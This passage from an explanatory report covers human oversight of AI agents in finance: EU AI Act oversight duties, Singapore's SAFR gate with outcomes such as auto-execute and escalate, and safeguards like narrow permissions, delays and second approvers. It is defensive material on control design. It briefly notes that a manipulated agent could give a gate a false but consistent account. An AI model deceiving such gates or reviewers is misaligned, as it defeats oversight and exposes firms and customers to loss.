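Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk AI systems. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

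- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the organisation that uses the system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A clerk whom a director can easily overrule may not have enough authority.

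Explanations serve the first and third points most directly. The second requires awareness of automation bias, which is easier to provide than resistance to it. The article sets no share of errors that overseers must catch, so a provider could add a warning about the bias without knowing whether it changes any decision. The Straits Times notes that many people trust machines even when warned not to. Planted test cases would show whether a warning changes reviewers' decisions.

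These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The invoice gate probably falls outside both groups, because the list covers assessments of people's creditworthiness but exempts systems that detect financial fraud.

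### Escalation in Singapore's framework

On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a framework closer to the invoice case, called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). MAS developed it with eight companies, including HSBC, JPMorganChase and Visa. SAFR puts no legal duty on banks, and Baker McKenzie (2026) points out that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation.

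As Rajah & Tann's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains, the agent's proposal comes with a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and what evidence supports it. The gate confirms the agent's identity, compares the proposal with the institution's rules and picks one of four outcomes, which PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* describes:

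| Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|
| Auto-execute | The action runs |
| Observe | The action runs, with a flag for review |
| Escalate | The action waits for a person's approval |
| Deny | The action doesn't run |

The "observe" outcome partly addresses the problem of missed actions because it marks some allowed actions for later review. The "escalate" outcome is a hold. *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) lists five factors that help determine the outcome: whether the action is reversible, the money at stake, the effect on customers, regulatory sensitivity, and how unusual the action is. An irreversible payment of 18,400 euros to a new account would be a good candidate for escalation.

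Boksic works for a company that sells monitoring software, but he quotes the framework's criticism that today's escalations consist of "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", without a deadline or an audit record. To meet this criticism, an escalation needs organised evidence, a time limit and a log entry. SAFR's log records the agent's proposal, the authority behind it, the rules applied, the outcome and its basis, and the time each stage took. Those times could later show whether a reviewer had any real chance to check.

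The evidence still begins with the agent's own account. According to Boksic, a manipulated agent could submit a false but internally consistent account under the framework. The gate therefore has to compare the account with records the agent didn't write, as Zhu and Wang's design does.

A separate Singapore framework, from the digital and media regulator IMDA, calls for human approval of high-stakes or irreversible actions and for regular audits of whether the oversight remains effective. The call for audits comes closer to Green's demand for evidence.

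SAFR is still developing. *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS has released open-source software that implements it. *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details*, in The Straits Times, reports that in November MAS announced a "know your agent" protocol, which would give a bank information on whom an agent represents and what it may do.

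### Safeguards that don't rest on one reviewer

Human review is expensive as well as fallible. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by a software company's field technology chief, cites a McKinsey finding that oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one banking customer-service agent. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends automating small, pre-approved payments and escalating unusual amounts and new counterparties. For the escalated actions, a company can often choose a safeguard that works even when the reviewer is tired or wrong.

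The most direct safeguard is to take away the permission. Menon advises never giving an agent standing access where it could do damage that it can't undo. If the invoice agent can pay only accounts on a list that it can't edit, the fraudulent email achieves nothing until a person adds the new account. The risk is then that someone adds a fraudulent account, so the notice about the missing call-back should appear when a person changes the list. This is worthwhile because a company with 50 invoices a week may have only three changed accounts to confirm. Narrow permissions suit work where the company knows in advance what the agent will legitimately need to do. They would repeatedly block a coding agent that needs new commands every day.

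For file edits, drafts and settings, it is often better to make the action reversible and let it run. Undo also covers harmful actions that the gate missed, if someone notices in time. A 30-day backup doesn't help with a deletion discovered on day 40. Payments need a different approach. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) classes them as actions that nobody can compensate for afterwards, so it requires explicit approval before they run.

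A delay helps when new information is likely to arrive. Suppose the company writes to the supplier's old contact address and waits two days before paying, and three frauds in ten come to light in that time. With a 17% chance of fraud, the wait prevents an expected loss of

$$0.17 \times 0.3 \times 18{,}400 \approx 938 \text{ euros}$$

The delay costs at most 200 euros if the payment is late, and nothing if the invoice isn't due yet. A phone call would prevent much more, so the delay is mainly for suppliers who can't be reached and payments that nobody will review. The gate also has to check again when the delay ends, or the money will be sent despite the supplier's warning.

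A second approver still relies on judgement, though no longer on one person's. If each reviewer misses a share *m* of the frauds and their mistakes have a correlation of *ρ*, the share that both miss is

$$m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

If two reviewers each miss half of the bad actions, both will miss 25% of them when their mistakes are independent and 40% when their mistakes have a correlation of 0.6. Their mistakes will often be related, because both see the same screen and the second may assume that the first has made the phone call. Giving them different tasks works better, with one examining the purchase order and the other making the call. A second approver is worthwhile for rare, large and irreversible actions, and where the first reviewer might be dishonest or under pressure.

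Some losses can also be shared instead of prevented. Fortune (2026) reports on the Agentic Risk Standard, a proposal from researchers at Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and two start-ups to protect agents' transactions with measures like escrow and insurance. Compensation can replace lost money but can't make leaked customer data private again.

Explanation with a human reviewer is the better choice when the company can't write the rule in advance, the loss would be large, and the reviewer can settle the open question cheaply. In practice the choice could look like this:

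| Action | Better safeguard | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Small payment to a confirmed account | Automatic approval under a monthly cap | A review costs more than the likely loss |
| Large payment to a changed account | The missing support and a phone call | One call settles who owns the account |
| The same payment, but the supplier doesn't answer | A delay and a new check | The supplier may still respond |
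| Edits to files with backups | Automatic approval with undo | A mistake costs little if someone notices it in time |
| Deleting the only copy of the accounts | A second approver | The action is rare, and nobody can reverse it |
| Sending customer data to an unknown address | No permission | Nobody can take the data back |
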